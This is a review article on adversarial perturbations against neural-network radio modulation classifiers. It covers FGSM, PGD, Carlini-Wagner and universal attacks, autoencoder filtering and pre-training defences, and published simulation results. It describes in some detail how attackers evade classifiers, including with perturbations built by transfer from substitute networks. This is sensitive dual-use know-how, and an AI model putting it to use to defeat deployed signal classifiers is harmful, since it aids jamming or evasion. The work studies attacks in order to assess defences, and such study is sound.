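# Autoencoder defences for radio-signal classifiers and their limits against adaptive attackers

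## Radio classifiers, adversarial perturbations and what the attacker knows

A radio classifier is a program that labels a short recording of a radio signal, for example with the scheme used to carry its data or the device that sent it. Many of these programs are now neural networks, and an attacker can make them output a wrong label by adding a small, specially computed disturbance to the signal. Neural networks that label images have the same weakness. One proposed defence is an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input after passing it through a narrow internal layer. Engineers either place it before the classifier to clean the signal or use it to shape the classifier's first layers in training. How much protection it gives depends heavily on what the attacker knows about it.

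### What a radio classifier does

Most of the research concerns modulation classification. A transmitter sends bits by modulating a carrier wave, which means varying its amplitude, phase or frequency according to one of many standard schemes. BPSK switches the carrier between two opposite phases, so each symbol (one setting of the wave, held for a short fixed time) carries one bit. QPSK uses four phases to carry two bits per symbol, and 16QAM uses sixteen combinations of amplitude and phase to carry four. The intended receiver normally knows the scheme beforehand, but any other receiver has to work it out from the signal.

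Third parties have both civilian and military reasons to identify a signal's modulation. O'Shea, Corgan and Clancy (2016), in *Convolutional Radio Modulation Recognition Networks*, consider spectrum sharing, where a radio that borrows an idle frequency needs to recognise who else is transmitting nearby. O'Shea, Roy and Clancy (2017), in *Over the Air Deep Learning Based Radio Signal Classification*, add interference monitoring, fault detection, and regulatory and defence work. Lin, Zhao and colleagues, in *Threats of Adversarial Attacks in DNN-Based Modulation Recognition*, list choosing a jamming method among the military uses and identifying air-traffic-control signals among the civilian ones. Radio-frequency fingerprinting is the related task of identifying the individual device. *Deep Learning for Large-Scale Real-World ACARS and ADS-B Radio Signal Classification* (2019), a study of aircraft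 signals, treats fingerprinting and modulation classification as the two main branches of the field.

The input to the network is a list of I/Q samples. The receiver compares the incoming wave with a cosine and a sine at the carrier frequency, and at each clock tick records how much of each is present. The two resulting numbers, I (in-phase) and Q (quadrature), are the coordinates of a point whose distance from the origin is the amplitude and whose angle is the phase. O'Shea and colleagues (2016) arranged N such pairs in an array of two rows and N columns and fed it to a convolutional network, a design borrowed from image recognition in which small filters slide along the array and respond to local patterns. The last layer scores every class, and the highest-scoring class becomes the label. Other layouts also work; for example, Kokalj-Filipovic, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigation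 of Adversarial Examples in RF Deep Classifiers Utilizing AutoEncoder Pre-training*, interleaved the pairs into a single row, so that 1,024 samples became 2,048 input numbers.

Every recording also contains noise. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the signal's power divided by the noise's power, usually given in decibels (ten times the base-ten logarithm of the ratio). At 0 dB the two powers are equal, at 10 dB the signal has ten times the noise's power, and at −20 dB it has a hundredth. Accuracy rises steeply with SNR but need not reach 100%. At 18 dB the 2016 network still mistook some 8PSK signals for QPSK. No classifier could have avoided all of those errors, because a short stretch of 8PSK, which has eight phases, may happen to use only the four that QPSK has.

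RML2016.10a is one of two public datasets that recur throughout the literature. It was simulated with the GNU Radio software and covers eight digital and three analogue modulation types at 20 SNR levels from −20 to 18 dB. *Data Augmentation for Deep Learning-based Radio Modulation Classification* (2019) reports that the dataset has 1,000 recordings for each combination of modulation type and SNR level, 220,000 in all, and that the simulation includes frequency errors, echoes and noise. Each recording is 128 I/Q samples long, which is at most 16 symbols at about eight samples per symbol.

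RML2018.01A comes from 2017 work by O'Shea and colleagues. It has 24 modulation types, from simple on-off keying to 256QAM, in recordings of 1,024 samples at signal-to-noise ratios from −20 to 30 dB. O'Shea and colleagues simulated the signals and also sent them between two software radios across a laboratory. They did not expect close to 100% accuracy on the full set, and researchers often use an easier part of it. Kokalj-Filipovic and colleagues used four modulation types and came close to 100% above 14 dB. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples*, kept all 24 types but used only the recordings at 10 dB. Accuracies on such different subsets can't be compared directly, because random guessing scores 25% on four types and about 4% on 24.

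### Adversarial perturbations and how attackers compute them

Write $x$ for the recording, $\theta$ for the network's parameters and $\hat{l}(x,\theta)$ for the label it outputs. Sadeghi and Larsson (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification*, who brought these attacks to modulation classifiers, define the adversarial perturbation of $x$ as the solution of

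$$\min_{r}\ \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{l}(x+r,\theta)\neq\hat{l}(x,\theta),$$

in words, the weakest addition that changes the label. An attacker who wants one particular wrong label, such as QPSK for a BPSK signal, has a harder task; the literature calls this a targeted attack.

Nobody can solve this problem exactly for a large network, so practical attacks approximate it by means of the loss $L(\theta,x,y)$, a number that is large when the network gives the true label $y$ a low score. Training adjusts $\theta$ to lower the loss. The attacker leaves $\theta$ alone and adjusts $x$ to raise it. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does so in one step:

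$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the rate at which the loss grows with each input number. If the attacker can change each number by at most $\varepsilon$, and the loss is approximately linear over that range, the best attack is to change every number by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. The sign of the gradient gives that direction. On I/Q data, FGSM shifts every I and Q value by $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$.

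Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the move in smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and computes a fresh gradient each time:

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(x^{(t)} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{(t)},y)\big)\Big).$$

The projection $\Pi_{\varepsilon}$ keeps each number within $\varepsilon$ of its original value. Liu and colleagues, for instance, use ten steps of $\varepsilon/4$. PGD is usually a stronger attack than FGSM for the same $\varepsilon$ because it can follow the curve of the loss, while FGSM assumes the loss is linear.

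Both methods do far more damage than random noise. Flowers, Buehrer and Headley (2019), in *Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications*, used FGSM to attack a network trained on RML2016.10a. A perturbation with a tenth of the signal's power pushed accuracy below random guessing, while Gaussian noise needed about six times as much power to do the same. Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic (2026), in *Vector Quantized Information Bottleneck Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks on Modulation Classifiers*, report that PGD with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ cut an undefended classifier's accuracy on six waveform types from 100% to about 33%.

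The step $\varepsilon$ limits the change in each I or Q value. Comparing a perturbation with the signal or the noise requires its power, so Sadeghi and Larsson introduced the perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR). If a signal has average power 1, meaning that $I^2+Q^2$ averages 1, FGSM with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ changes both I and Q by $\pm 0.1$ in each complex sample. The perturbation's power is then $0.1^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.02$, and the PSR is $10\log_{10}0.02 \approx -17$ dB. At an SNR of 10 dB, the noise has power 0.1, so the perturbation has a fifth of the noise's power, which puts it 7 dB below the noise.

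That arithmetic depends on the signal's scale, which varies between papers, so an $\varepsilon$ quoted without that scale is nearly useless as a measure of attack strength. Flowers and colleagues equate a PSR of −10 dB with $\varepsilon \approx 0.079$. This step is smaller than in the example, but the perturbation is stronger relative to the signal because they give each symbol an energy of 1 and spread it over eight samples, so the signal's power per sample is only 1/8. A signal of unit power would need $\varepsilon \approx 0.22$ for the same ratio.

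The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest perturbation that works, rather than the most harmful one within a fixed budget. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) describes using gradient descent to minimise a sum of two terms. The first is the squared size of the perturbation, and the second measures how far the score of the wrong class the attacker wants trails the best score among the other classes. A constant sets the balance between the two terms, and the attacker finds a good value for it by binary search. The attacker can also require the wrong class to lead by a chosen margin, which gives a larger perturbation and a more confident error. The scores are those the network computes before converting them to probabilities, because probabilities vary over several orders of magnitude and would upset the balance.

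All three methods compute a separate perturbation for each recording, so the attacker must have the recording first. But an attacker interfering with a live transmission does not know what the other party is about to send. *Robust Adversarial Attacks Against DNN-Based Wireless Communication Systems* (Bahramali, Nasr and colleagues, 2021) therefore uses universal perturbations, which are fixed patterns that cause errors on most signals. Sadeghi and Larsson had already found a way to build one with little computation. They collect the gradient directions for a few dozen recordings, extract the direction these have most in common (their first principal component) and scale it to the permitted power. At a PSR of −10 dB, such a pattern halved the classifier's accuracy. It worked almost as well when they shifted it in time, so the attacker need not synchronise with the transmitter.

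A defender who learns a single fixed perturbation can subtract it, so Bahramali and colleagues trained a network that generates many different universal perturbations. Against a defender who tried subtraction, their attack reduced accuracy from 0.69 to 0.23, while the single perturbation reduced it only to 0.67.

### What "imperceptible" means for a radio signal

An image perturbation counts as small if people looking at the image don't notice it. People don't inspect I/Q samples that way, and radio researchers have not agreed on a substitute test. Sadeghi and Larsson call a perturbation imperceptible if its power does not exceed that of the noise. The example above easily meets this criterion, but so does one of their attacks that changed every label. Lin and colleagues require the waveform to stay consistent before and after the attack. Kokalj-Filipovic and colleagues base their definition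 on the signal's purpose, calling a deformation imperceptible if the intended receiver can remove it with its usual filters or error-correcting codes, keeping the bit-error rate (the share of bits decoded wrongly) close to that of the clean signal.

Perturbations of the same relative power can affect the bit-error rate very differently depending on the modulation. Flowers and colleagues used a strong perturbation, 4 dB below the signal. With BPSK, classification accuracy dropped to about zero and the bit-error rate did not noticeably change, provided the SNR was above 15 dB. With 16QAM, the receiver got about 16% of the bits wrong even without noise, because 16QAM's sixteen settings lie much closer together than BPSK's two at the same power. *How to Make 5G Communications "Invisible"* (2020) also finds 16QAM more fragile than QPSK, and proposes using the bit-error curves to determine the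 largest permissible perturbation.

### Who adds the perturbation

A low bit-error rate matters most clearly when a transmitter perturbs its own signal, because its partner must still be able to decode the message. Kokalj-Filipovic and colleagues describe a jammer that listens for BPSK and transmits interference as soon as it recognises some. Many protocols send their preambles and acknowledgements in BPSK, and losing a preamble means losing the whole packet, so the transmitter disguises its BPSK as QPSK. *Effects of Forward Error Correction on Communications Aware Evasion Attacks* (2020) replaces the jammer with an eavesdropper, and *Robust Eavesdropping in the Presence of Adversarial Communications for RF Fingerprinting* (2025) considers device identification. In these cases the "attacker" is the party trying to hide, and the defended classifier belongs to the jammer or eavesdropper.

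A third party that transmits a perturbation is in a weaker position. *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers* (Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues, 2020) models the received signal as the sum of the transmitter's signal, the adversary's perturbation and noise. The perturbation has a limited power budget and travels over its own path, which weakens it and shifts its phase. The third party may be hostile, or it may be a friendly station shielding someone else's transmission from an eavesdropper.

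Many simulations skip over-the-air transmission and add the perturbation directly to the classifier's input. Flowers and colleagues consider this useful for finding the worst case but less realistic, because it assumes the attacker has already broken into the receiver. Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic suggest a more plausible setting for this attack, mobile networks built from several vendors' components, which store I/Q data and pass it to one another.

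### What the attacker knows

The usual way of grading attackers by knowledge comes from image research. Carlini and Wagner tested ten methods of detecting adversarial images against three kinds of attacker: a zero-knowledge attacker, who is unaware of the detector; a limited-knowledge attacker, who knows the method but does not have the trained detector; and a perfect-knowledge attacker, who has the trained detector as well. In one test, a network retrained to flag adversarial handwritten digits caught 98.5% of those made by the zero-knowledge attacker. When they computed the perturbations on the retrained network itself, the attack succeeded every time, with perturbations only about 10% larger than those needed against the unprotected network.

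An attacker without the target's parameters can still rely on transfer, the tendency of a perturbation computed on one model to work on another trained for the same task. Sadeghi and Larsson built a universal perturbation on a substitute network with a quite different design and found it roughly as effective against their radio classifier as one built on the classifier itself. *Black-box Adversarial ML Attack on Modulation Classification* (2019) reports a 60% drop in performance for two types of network attacked this way. An attacker who can send inputs to the target and read the labels can use them to train the substitute, as Lin and colleagues did. In *SoK*, a survey of image attacks, Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024) conclude that transfer may be easier than researchers had thought.

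Attackers are commonly described as white-box (they know all the classifier's parameters), grey-box (they know its design but not all its parameters) or black-box (they know neither), but radio papers use these terms loosely. Kim and colleagues' white-box attacker also knows the signal arriving at the receiver and the state of the channel. Flowers and colleagues use "black-box" for an attacker who has the complete training data.

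A defence makes the term "white-box" even more ambiguous. If a filter $F$, such as an autoencoder, processes the input $x$ before a classifier $C$, the label becomes $C(F(x))$. An attacker who has every parameter of $C$ and computes gradients on $C$ alone is white-box with respect to the classifier but knows nothing about the defence. The table therefore lists knowledge of the classifier and knowledge of the defence separately.

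| Attacker | Knows about the classifier | Knows about the filter | Computes the perturbation on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oblivious, by transfer | The task, perhaps the training data | Nothing; assumes there is none | A substitute classifier |
| Oblivious, with the classifier (some radio papers: "semi-white-box") | All parameters | Nothing; assumes there is none | The classifier alone, $C(x)$ |
| Adaptive black-box | Little; may be able to query the whole system | Knows or guesses that one exists | A substitute for the combined system, or its answers to queries |
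| Adaptive grey-box | Design, perhaps parameters | Design and training method, not the parameters | A home-made copy of the filter joined to a classifier |
| Adaptive white-box | All parameters | All parameters | The combined system, $C(F(x))$ |

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue that only a fully informed attacker is a proper test. They appeal to Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works, and they call resistance to an unaware attacker "an absolute bare-minimum". A defence that withstands a fully informed attacker will also withstand less informed ones, but the reverse does not follow. The informed attack must also be a good one, because some defences flatten or scramble the gradient so that PGD fails even though harmful perturbations still exist. An attacker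 can still find these perturbations with queries or a different loss function.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) sets a lower minimum, under which the attacker knows the architecture and training algorithm and can query the model. A defender could then keep a filter's parameters secret. Carlini and colleagues accept such secrets if the defender can easily replace them and an attacker cannot extract them by querying. The defender can replace the parameters by training another filter, but it is harder to guarantee that queries won't reveal them. The attacker might not even need them, because attacks developed on a similar filter may transfer to the original.

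## How autoencoders are used against perturbations

An autoencoder is a pair of networks. The encoder $f$ compresses the input $x$ into a shorter list of numbers, and the decoder $g$ rebuilds $x$ from that list as well as it can. The short list is the bottleneck. Training adjusts both networks to minimise the squared error

$$\|x-g(f(x))\|_2^2,$$

averaged over the training recordings, and needs no labels.

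*Stacked Denoising Autoencoders* (Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues, 2010) points out that the two networks could reach zero error by copying the input if the middle list were as long as the input. A shorter list forces lossy compression, and training keeps the information that most reduces the squared error. When both networks are linear, the result is essentially principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most.

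A denoising autoencoder (DAE) is trained to reconstruct a clean input $x$ from a corrupted copy $\tilde{x}$. With $F(x)=g(f(x))$ for the whole autoencoder, the training error becomes $\|x-F(\tilde{x})\|_2^2$. Copying the input no longer gives zero error, because it reproduces the corruption. Radio papers use the name loosely. For example, *Hybrid Noise-Resilient Deep Learning Architecture for Modulation Classification in Cognitive Radio Networks* (Ivanov, Tonchev and colleagues, 2019) calls its network a denoising autoencoder, although the network was trained on undistorted waveforms and given distorted ones only afterwards.

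An "autoencoder communication system" is a radio link designed as an autoencoder, not a defence. *Physical Adversarial Attacks Against End-to-End Autoencoder Communication Systems* (Sadeghi and Larsson, 2019) presents attacks on such systems, in which the encoder is a transmitter, the decoder is a receiver, and engineers train the two jointly to carry messages across a noisy channel.

### Training on Gaussian noise or on adversarial examples

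The corruption can be random noise or a computed attack. Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, tried both on four classifiers of handwritten digits, against an oblivious attacker. Without a filter, the classifiers misread nearly every attacked digit. An autoencoder trained on the protected classifier's own adversarial examples cut the error rate to between 2.2% and 2.7%. One trained on Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, on pixels scaled from 0 to 1, cut it to between 4.9% and 11.5%. That is two to four times as many errors, though Gu and Rigazio describe the result as almost as good. Training with stronger noise led to higher error rates.

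An autoencoder trained only to remove Gaussian noise will probably remove adversarial perturbations less well. Gaussian noise spreads its power evenly over all directions, so in a recording of 2,048 numbers, only 1/2,048 of the power falls, on average, along any one direction. An adversarial perturbation puts all its power into a direction that harms the classifier, and the autoencoder's training data rarely include such a shift.

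A drawback of training on adversarial examples is that the defender must choose which attack to use. Meng (2017), in *MagNet*, a defence for image classifiers, objects that the result is specific to the process that generated the examples, and trains on normal images only. Sahay, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning-Based Power Allocation in Massive MIMO*, choose PGD, expecting a filter trained on it to also handle weaker gradient attacks such as FGSM. The classifier used to generate the examples also matters. In Gu and Rigazio's tests, filters transferred well between similar networks, but errors reached 9.2% when the training examples came from a convolutional network and the attacked digits came from a different design.

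Both teams that trained on adversarial examples also put clean inputs in the training set, each with itself as the target. The receiver can't distinguish attacked inputs from clean ones, so the filter has to process all of them. A filter trained only on attacked inputs would learn to subtract a perturbation whether or not there was one. With clean inputs included, Gu and Rigazio's filters raised the error on unattacked digits by about a third of a percentage point at most.

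### Using the encoder to initialise the classifier

Kokalj-Filipovic and colleagues use an autoencoder only during training. Their encoder has the same convolutional and pooling layers as the classifier and reduces 2,048 numbers to 256. The decoder mirrors the encoder. They train the pair to reproduce its input, discard the decoder, copy the encoder's weights into the classifier, and then train the classifier's last layers to assign labels. They remark that the encoder layers "have not been trained on this network", which suggests that the copied weights stay fixed. In the more usual form of pre-training, which Vincent and colleagues describe, training on labels also adjusts the copied weights.

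In operation, the received signal goes into the classifier unfiltered. Layers trained to rebuild whole waveforms are meant to respond to their main features and ignore the small details an attacker exploits. Kokalj-Filipovic and colleagues used a plain autoencoder and left a denoising one to future work.

This design has no separate filter for an attacker to overlook, so white-box access to the deployed classifier's parameters gives the attacker the whole defence. Computing gradients on that network amounts to an adaptive attack, even if the attacker does not know that an autoencoder was involved.

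### Filtering every input

A filter leaves the classifier alone and changes what reaches it. Sahay and colleagues give a full recipe, for a network that divides a base station's transmit power among its users. Its inputs are the users' positions instead of I/Q samples, but the steps carry over to a radio classifier:

1. Train the main network in the ordinary way.
2. For every training input, compute a PGD perturbation from the main network's gradients.
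3. Pair each perturbed input with its clean original, and each clean input with itself.
4. Train the autoencoder on all these pairs to minimise the squared error.
5. In operation, pass every input through the autoencoder and give the main network only the output.

Meng's filter, which *MagNet* calls a reformer, is trained without adversarial examples or access to the classifier, so the same filter can protect several classifiers.

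The classifier was not trained on filtered inputs and may fail on them. Ivanov and colleagues, who were studying noise and fading, not attacks, found that a recurrent classifier could not recognise their autoencoder's output at all, so they had to feed it the unfiltered signal. *Feature Losses for Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes how even a small perturbation left by a plain denoiser can grow from layer to layer inside the classifier until the label changes. Squared error at the input does not measure this growth. The paper summarises work by Liao and colleagues (2018), who therefore trained their image denoiser to make the classifier's outputs match on clean and adversarial versions of the same picture.

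### Flagging inputs that reconstruct badly

An autoencoder can also flag suspect inputs. Meng trains one on normal images and measures the reconstruction error $\|x-F(x)\|_p$ for each new input, where $p$ sets how heavily the largest differences count. The autoencoder should reproduce inputs like its training data almost exactly, so a large error marks an input as suspect. Meng uses a separate set of normal images to choose the lowest threshold that keeps the number of normal images rejected within a set limit.

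Small perturbations may leave the reconstruction error low, so Meng's second test compares the classifier's class probabilities for $x$ and its reconstruction $F(x)$. These can differ sharply even when $x$ and $F(x)$ are nearly identical. *MagNet* rejects any input that a detector flags and filters the rest before classification.

The reconstruction test is harder to use on radio signals because their noise level varies. In the earlier example, the signal has power 1, the SNR is 10 dB and the perturbation has power 0.02. If the autoencoder returned the noise-free signal exactly, the squared error per I/Q sample would average 0.10 without the attack and about 0.12 with it. But a 1 dB drop in SNR without an attack would raise the error to about 0.126. A fixed threshold can't separate an attack from a drop in SNR, so the detector would also need a good estimate of the SNR.

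### Replacing the bottleneck with a codebook

Vector quantisation restricts an autoencoder's bottleneck to a fixed set of values. In an ordinary bottleneck, each number can take any value, so a small shift at the input usually causes a small shift at the output. *A look at adversarial attacks on radio waveforms from discrete latent space* (Garuso, Kokalj-Filipovic and Kaasaragadda, 2025) splits the encoder's output into 64 slices of 512 numbers each and replaces each slice with one of 128 entries from a codebook learned during training. The recording becomes a list of 64 integers, which the decoder uses to look up the entries and rebuild the waveform. If a perturbation is too weak to change which entries are chosen, the decoder receives the same input as it would without the attack.

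The actual scheme is less clear-cut, because the quantiser picks entries at random, with nearer ones more likely. Clean recordings therefore also give slightly different lists from one run to the next. The training loss used by Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}+\beta\,(\mathcal{L}_{\text{c}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{q}}+\mathrm{KL}),\qquad \beta=0.01.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}$ is the squared reconstruction error. The term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{c}}$ pulls the encoder's output towards the chosen codebook entries, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{q}}$ pulls those entries towards the encoder's output, and the KL term penalises choice probabilities that are not uniform over the codebook.

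The codebook can be part of a filter or part of the classifier. To build it into the classifier, Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic replace the decoder with layers that assign labels and use the usual classification loss in place of the reconstruction error. As with pre-training, an attacker who has this classifier's parameters also has the defence.

A perturbation strong enough to change which codebook entry is chosen abruptly changes the decoder's input. Liu and colleagues warn that under strong attacks such errors can carry through into the reconstruction. Garuso and colleagues noticed that attacked recordings of 2FSK, a simple modulation with two frequencies, used entries that clean recordings did not. They conjecture that a codebook large enough for complicated modulations has spare entries for simple ones, and that the attack makes these spare entries more likely to be chosen.

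### The low-dimensional-surface argument

All these designs rest on a geometric argument. A recording of 128 I/Q samples is a point in a space of 256 dimensions, and most points in that space look nothing like a signal. At eight samples per symbol, the recording covers 16 symbols. A noise-free QPSK waveform is determined by the I and Q values of those symbols, a known pulse shape and a few quantities such as timing, so noise-free signals lie near a surface of little more than 32 dimensions. Meng makes the same assumption about images and calls the surface a manifold. A perturbation computed without regard to the surface will very probably push the signal off it, into a region where the classifier had no training data. The autoencoder's bottleneck can encode little besides positions on the surface, so the output should be a point on the surface close to the original signal.

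Alain and Bengio (2012), in *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution*, give this picture a mathematical basis. Let $p(x)$ be the probability density of the clean data. They prove that the best possible denoiser for Gaussian noise of small variance $\sigma^2$, judged by squared error, is

$$F^*(x)=x+\sigma^2\,\nabla_x\log p(x)+o(\sigma^2),$$

where the last term shrinks faster than $\sigma^2$. The gradient of $\log p$ points in the direction in which data become denser most quickly, so the filter moves each input that way. Changes across the surface largely disappear and changes along it survive, because the autoencoder needs those to tell one training example from another.

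The theorem assumes unlimited data and network capacity, and it does not involve labels. A one-dimensional example shows why the absence of labels matters. Suppose a clean input is either $-1$ or $+1$ with equal probability, as for a BPSK symbol, and the training noise has variance 0.1. The best denoiser is then $F^*(x)=\tanh(10x)$. If an attacker pushes $+1$ down to 0.4, the denoiser returns 0.999 and the attack fails. If the attacker pushes it to $-0.2$, the denoiser returns $-0.96$, which is even further from $+1$. Denoising helps as long as the perturbed input remains closer to its own class than to another, but past that point it moves the input further toward the wrong class.

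### How well the argument fits radio signals

Liu and colleagues assume, without testing this, that I/Q data lie near a low-dimensional surface, as images do. The assumption is reasonable for noise-free waveforms, but the dimension depends on the sampling rate. Most of the signals in Garuso and colleagues' data have two samples per symbol, so 1,024 samples (2,048 numbers) carry 512 symbols (1,024 free numbers). Projecting a random disturbance onto such a surface leaves about half its power, compared with an eighth at eight samples per symbol. A filter could remove more by using the fact that symbols take only a few values, but it would then do much of what a demodulator does.

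Receiver noise is a more serious difficulty because it affects every dimension. The "clean" recordings in a public radio dataset are scattered widely around the surface, and an autoencoder trained to reproduce them learns that noisy distribution. In the 10 dB example, the perturbation had a fifth of the noise's power. Adding it leaves the recording about where an ordinary noisy one might be, so the density gives the filter little basis for moving it back. The argument is therefore weakest for perturbations that are imperceptible by the noise-power criterion. A defender who simulates signals can use noise-free waveforms as training targets, but these do not exist for signals recorded off the air.

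Fading and echoes add further variation by changing a signal's strength and phase and overlaying delayed copies of it, so the same transmitted waveform arrives in many forms. Kokalj-Filipovic and colleagues note that a communications receiver corrects these effects but that they remain in the classifier's input. A filter trained without them may try to remove ordinary echoes, while one trained with them has to let through a wider range of distortions, possibly including an attacker's.

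At low SNR, a recording can be so noisy that either QPSK or 8PSK could have produced it. The filter that minimises squared error then returns a weighted average of the candidate waveforms, which may not resemble either modulation.

The radio experiments mostly exclude these conditions. Both vector-quantisation studies used high-SNR signals with no channel effects, and neither Kokalj-Filipovic and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues tested signals below 10 dB SNR. These results therefore come from conditions where the surface argument is most plausible.

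### Removing perturbations costs clean accuracy

A narrower bottleneck or stronger training noise makes an autoencoder discard more of both the perturbation and the signal. Squared error weights each part of the waveform by its power, but the label may depend on faint details, such as the closely spaced amplitude levels that distinguish high-order modulations. Kokalj-Filipovic and colleagues accept that removing minor features may lower accuracy in exchange for robustness.

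The codebook reduces a recording to 64 choices among 128 entries, or 448 bits, about 146 times fewer than the original takes up. 512 symbols of a 32-point modulation carry 2,560 bits of data, so the decoder can't reproduce the message, and a receiver that also had to decode it could not use the filtered signal. The decoder may still produce a waveform that looks like the right modulation, which can be enough for a classifier. The version with the codebook built in lost only about half a percentage point of accuracy on clean signals, with six well-separated waveform types.

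Clean accuracy falls much more when the classifier must distinguish 24 signal types, many of them similar. Liu and colleagues' denoiser, a relative of the autoencoder, has a setting that controls how much it alters the signal. Clean accuracy rose from 38% at the strongest setting they tested to 80% at the gentlest. Accuracy under a PGD attack with $\varepsilon=0.1$ peaked at 45% at an intermediate setting, where clean accuracy was only 54%. Stronger PGD attacks generally required heavier filtering. A defender who doesn't know how strong the attack will be, or whether there will be one, has to fix this setting in advance.

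## Simulations of autoencoder defences for modulation classifiers

### Pre-training against a one-step attack

Kokalj-Filipovic and colleagues tested autoencoder pre-training in 2019, when there were only a couple of papers on adversarial perturbations of radio signals. Their small first experiment used BPSK, QPSK, 8PSK and 16QAM recordings from RML2018.01A, each a list of 2,048 numbers. They trained the same convolutional classifier twice, once from scratch and once with its encoder layers copied from an autoencoder, and attacked both versions using FGSM with $\varepsilon=0.1$.

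The attack lowered the ordinary network's accuracy from close to 100% by an average of 30 percentage points or more. The pre-trained network lost noticeably less, but the size of the gain is uncertain because the paper shows it mainly as curves of accuracy against training time, and the text gives no figure for the pre-trained network under attack. Kokalj-Filipovic and colleagues acknowledge that pre-training didn't prevent all of the loss. They add that other attack methods gave similar results, but don't show those results.

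If the recordings have unit power, $\varepsilon=0.1$ gives a PSR of about −17 dB, so the perturbation is stronger than the noise in recordings with an SNR above 17 dB. These make up most of the recordings above 14 dB, the range in which the classifier was close to 100% accurate on clean signals.

In the main test, the attacker computed gradients on the deployed network, including its defence, which makes this a fairer test than many later ones. In a second, grey-box test, Kokalj-Filipovic and colleagues computed the perturbations on an ordinary network with the same layers and applied them to the pre-trained one. The pre-trained network also resisted these perturbations, though the ordinary network was slightly more accurate on clean signals.

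The main test's weakness is that FGSM takes a single step and can miss a harmful perturbation of the same size. The paper's plots give some reason to suspect that it did. On clean signals, the pre-trained network's class probabilities cluster more tightly around complete certainty than the ordinary network's do. When a network is nearly certain, the gradient of the usual loss is close to zero, and rounding errors can make its sign wrong. PGD, or an attack on the scores before the network converts them to probabilities, would have helped distinguish real robustness from an uninformative gradient.

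### Pre-training made attacks harder to detect

Kokalj-Filipovic and colleagues also asked whether a defender could combine pre-training with a statistical test that detects attacks. They used the two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to compare the class probabilities that a classifier of BPSK, QPSK and 8PSK gave for clean and for attacked recordings. The test returns a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if both sets of class probabilities came from the same distribution, so a value near zero indicates an attack.

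With the full dataset, the p-value was zero for every modulation on both networks. A receiver working in real time would have far fewer recordings to compare, so the researchers repeated the test with random sets of 50. As a control, they compared clean recordings with other clean recordings.

| Modulation | Ordinary network, attacked against clean | Ordinary network, clean against clean | Pre-trained network, attacked against clean | Pre-trained network, clean against clean |
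|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPSK | about 0 | 0.84 | 0.02 | 0.68 |
| QPSK | about 0 | 0.68 | about 0.16 | 0.84 |
| 8PSK | about 0 | 0.16 | 0.5 | 0.15 |

At the conventional cut-off of 0.05, the test detected the attack for all three modulations on the ordinary network, but only for BPSK on the pre-trained network. For 8PSK, the attacked outputs resembled the clean ones more than one clean set resembled another. The exact p-values mean little, because when two sets come from the same distribution, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The test detected the attack for fewer modulations on the pre-trained network because that network's output probabilities stayed along a few lines under attack, while the ordinary network's scattered widely. A defender who combines pre-training with the test therefore can't assume that the test will work as well as it did on an unprotected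 classifier.

### Pre-training against perturbations from another network

Sahay, Brinton and Love (2021), in *A Deep Ensemble-based Wireless Receiver Architecture for Mitigating Adversarial Attacks*, tested pre-training again for comparison with their own defence, an ensemble of networks whose outputs the receiver averages. Some of the networks use I/Q samples and others use the signal's frequency spectrum. The attacker knew nothing about any of the defences. They computed the perturbations on VT-CNN2, a convolutional network common in radio research, and relied on them transferring to the defended classifiers.

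One test used four modulation types from RML2016.10a (CPFSK, GFSK, PAM4 and QPSK) at an SNR of 18 dB. The attack was the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats FGSM in small steps much as PGD does. The perturbation was 8 dB above the noise, or about 10 dB below the signal. Accuracy was 22.23% without a defence and 65.33% with pre-training. A single network trained on copies of the signals with added Gaussian noise reached 47.86%, and the ensemble reached 90.53%.

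The gain of 43 points probably overstates the effect of pre-training. The undefended network appears to be VT-CNN2, which faced perturbations made for it, while the pre-trained network faced perturbations made for a different network. Elsewhere in the paper, Sahay and colleagues show that changing the network can be enough to protect a classifier. One of their classifiers, with both convolutional and recurrent layers, lost almost no accuracy to perturbations computed on three other designs, provided the perturbations were no stronger than the noise. A better baseline would have been a network with the same layers as the pre-trained one but no pre-training.

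They also used the Carlini-Wagner attack and varied $\kappa$, the margin by which the wrong class must lead. The accuracies on RML2016.10a were as follows.

| Margin $\kappa$ | I/Q input, VT-CNN2 | I/Q input, pre-trained | Frequency input, VT-CNN2 | Frequency input, pre-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.53% | 87.00% | 11.94% | 94.02% |
| 10 | 35.02% | 83.19% | 12.00% | 91.75% |
| 20 | 60.47% | 82.06% | 15.67% | 90.75% |
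| 30 | 71.61% | 82.08% | 16.36% | 89.58% |
| 40 | 86.14% | 86.58% | 17.58% | 88.33% |
| 50 | 94.13% | 89.39% | 18.44% | 87.11% |

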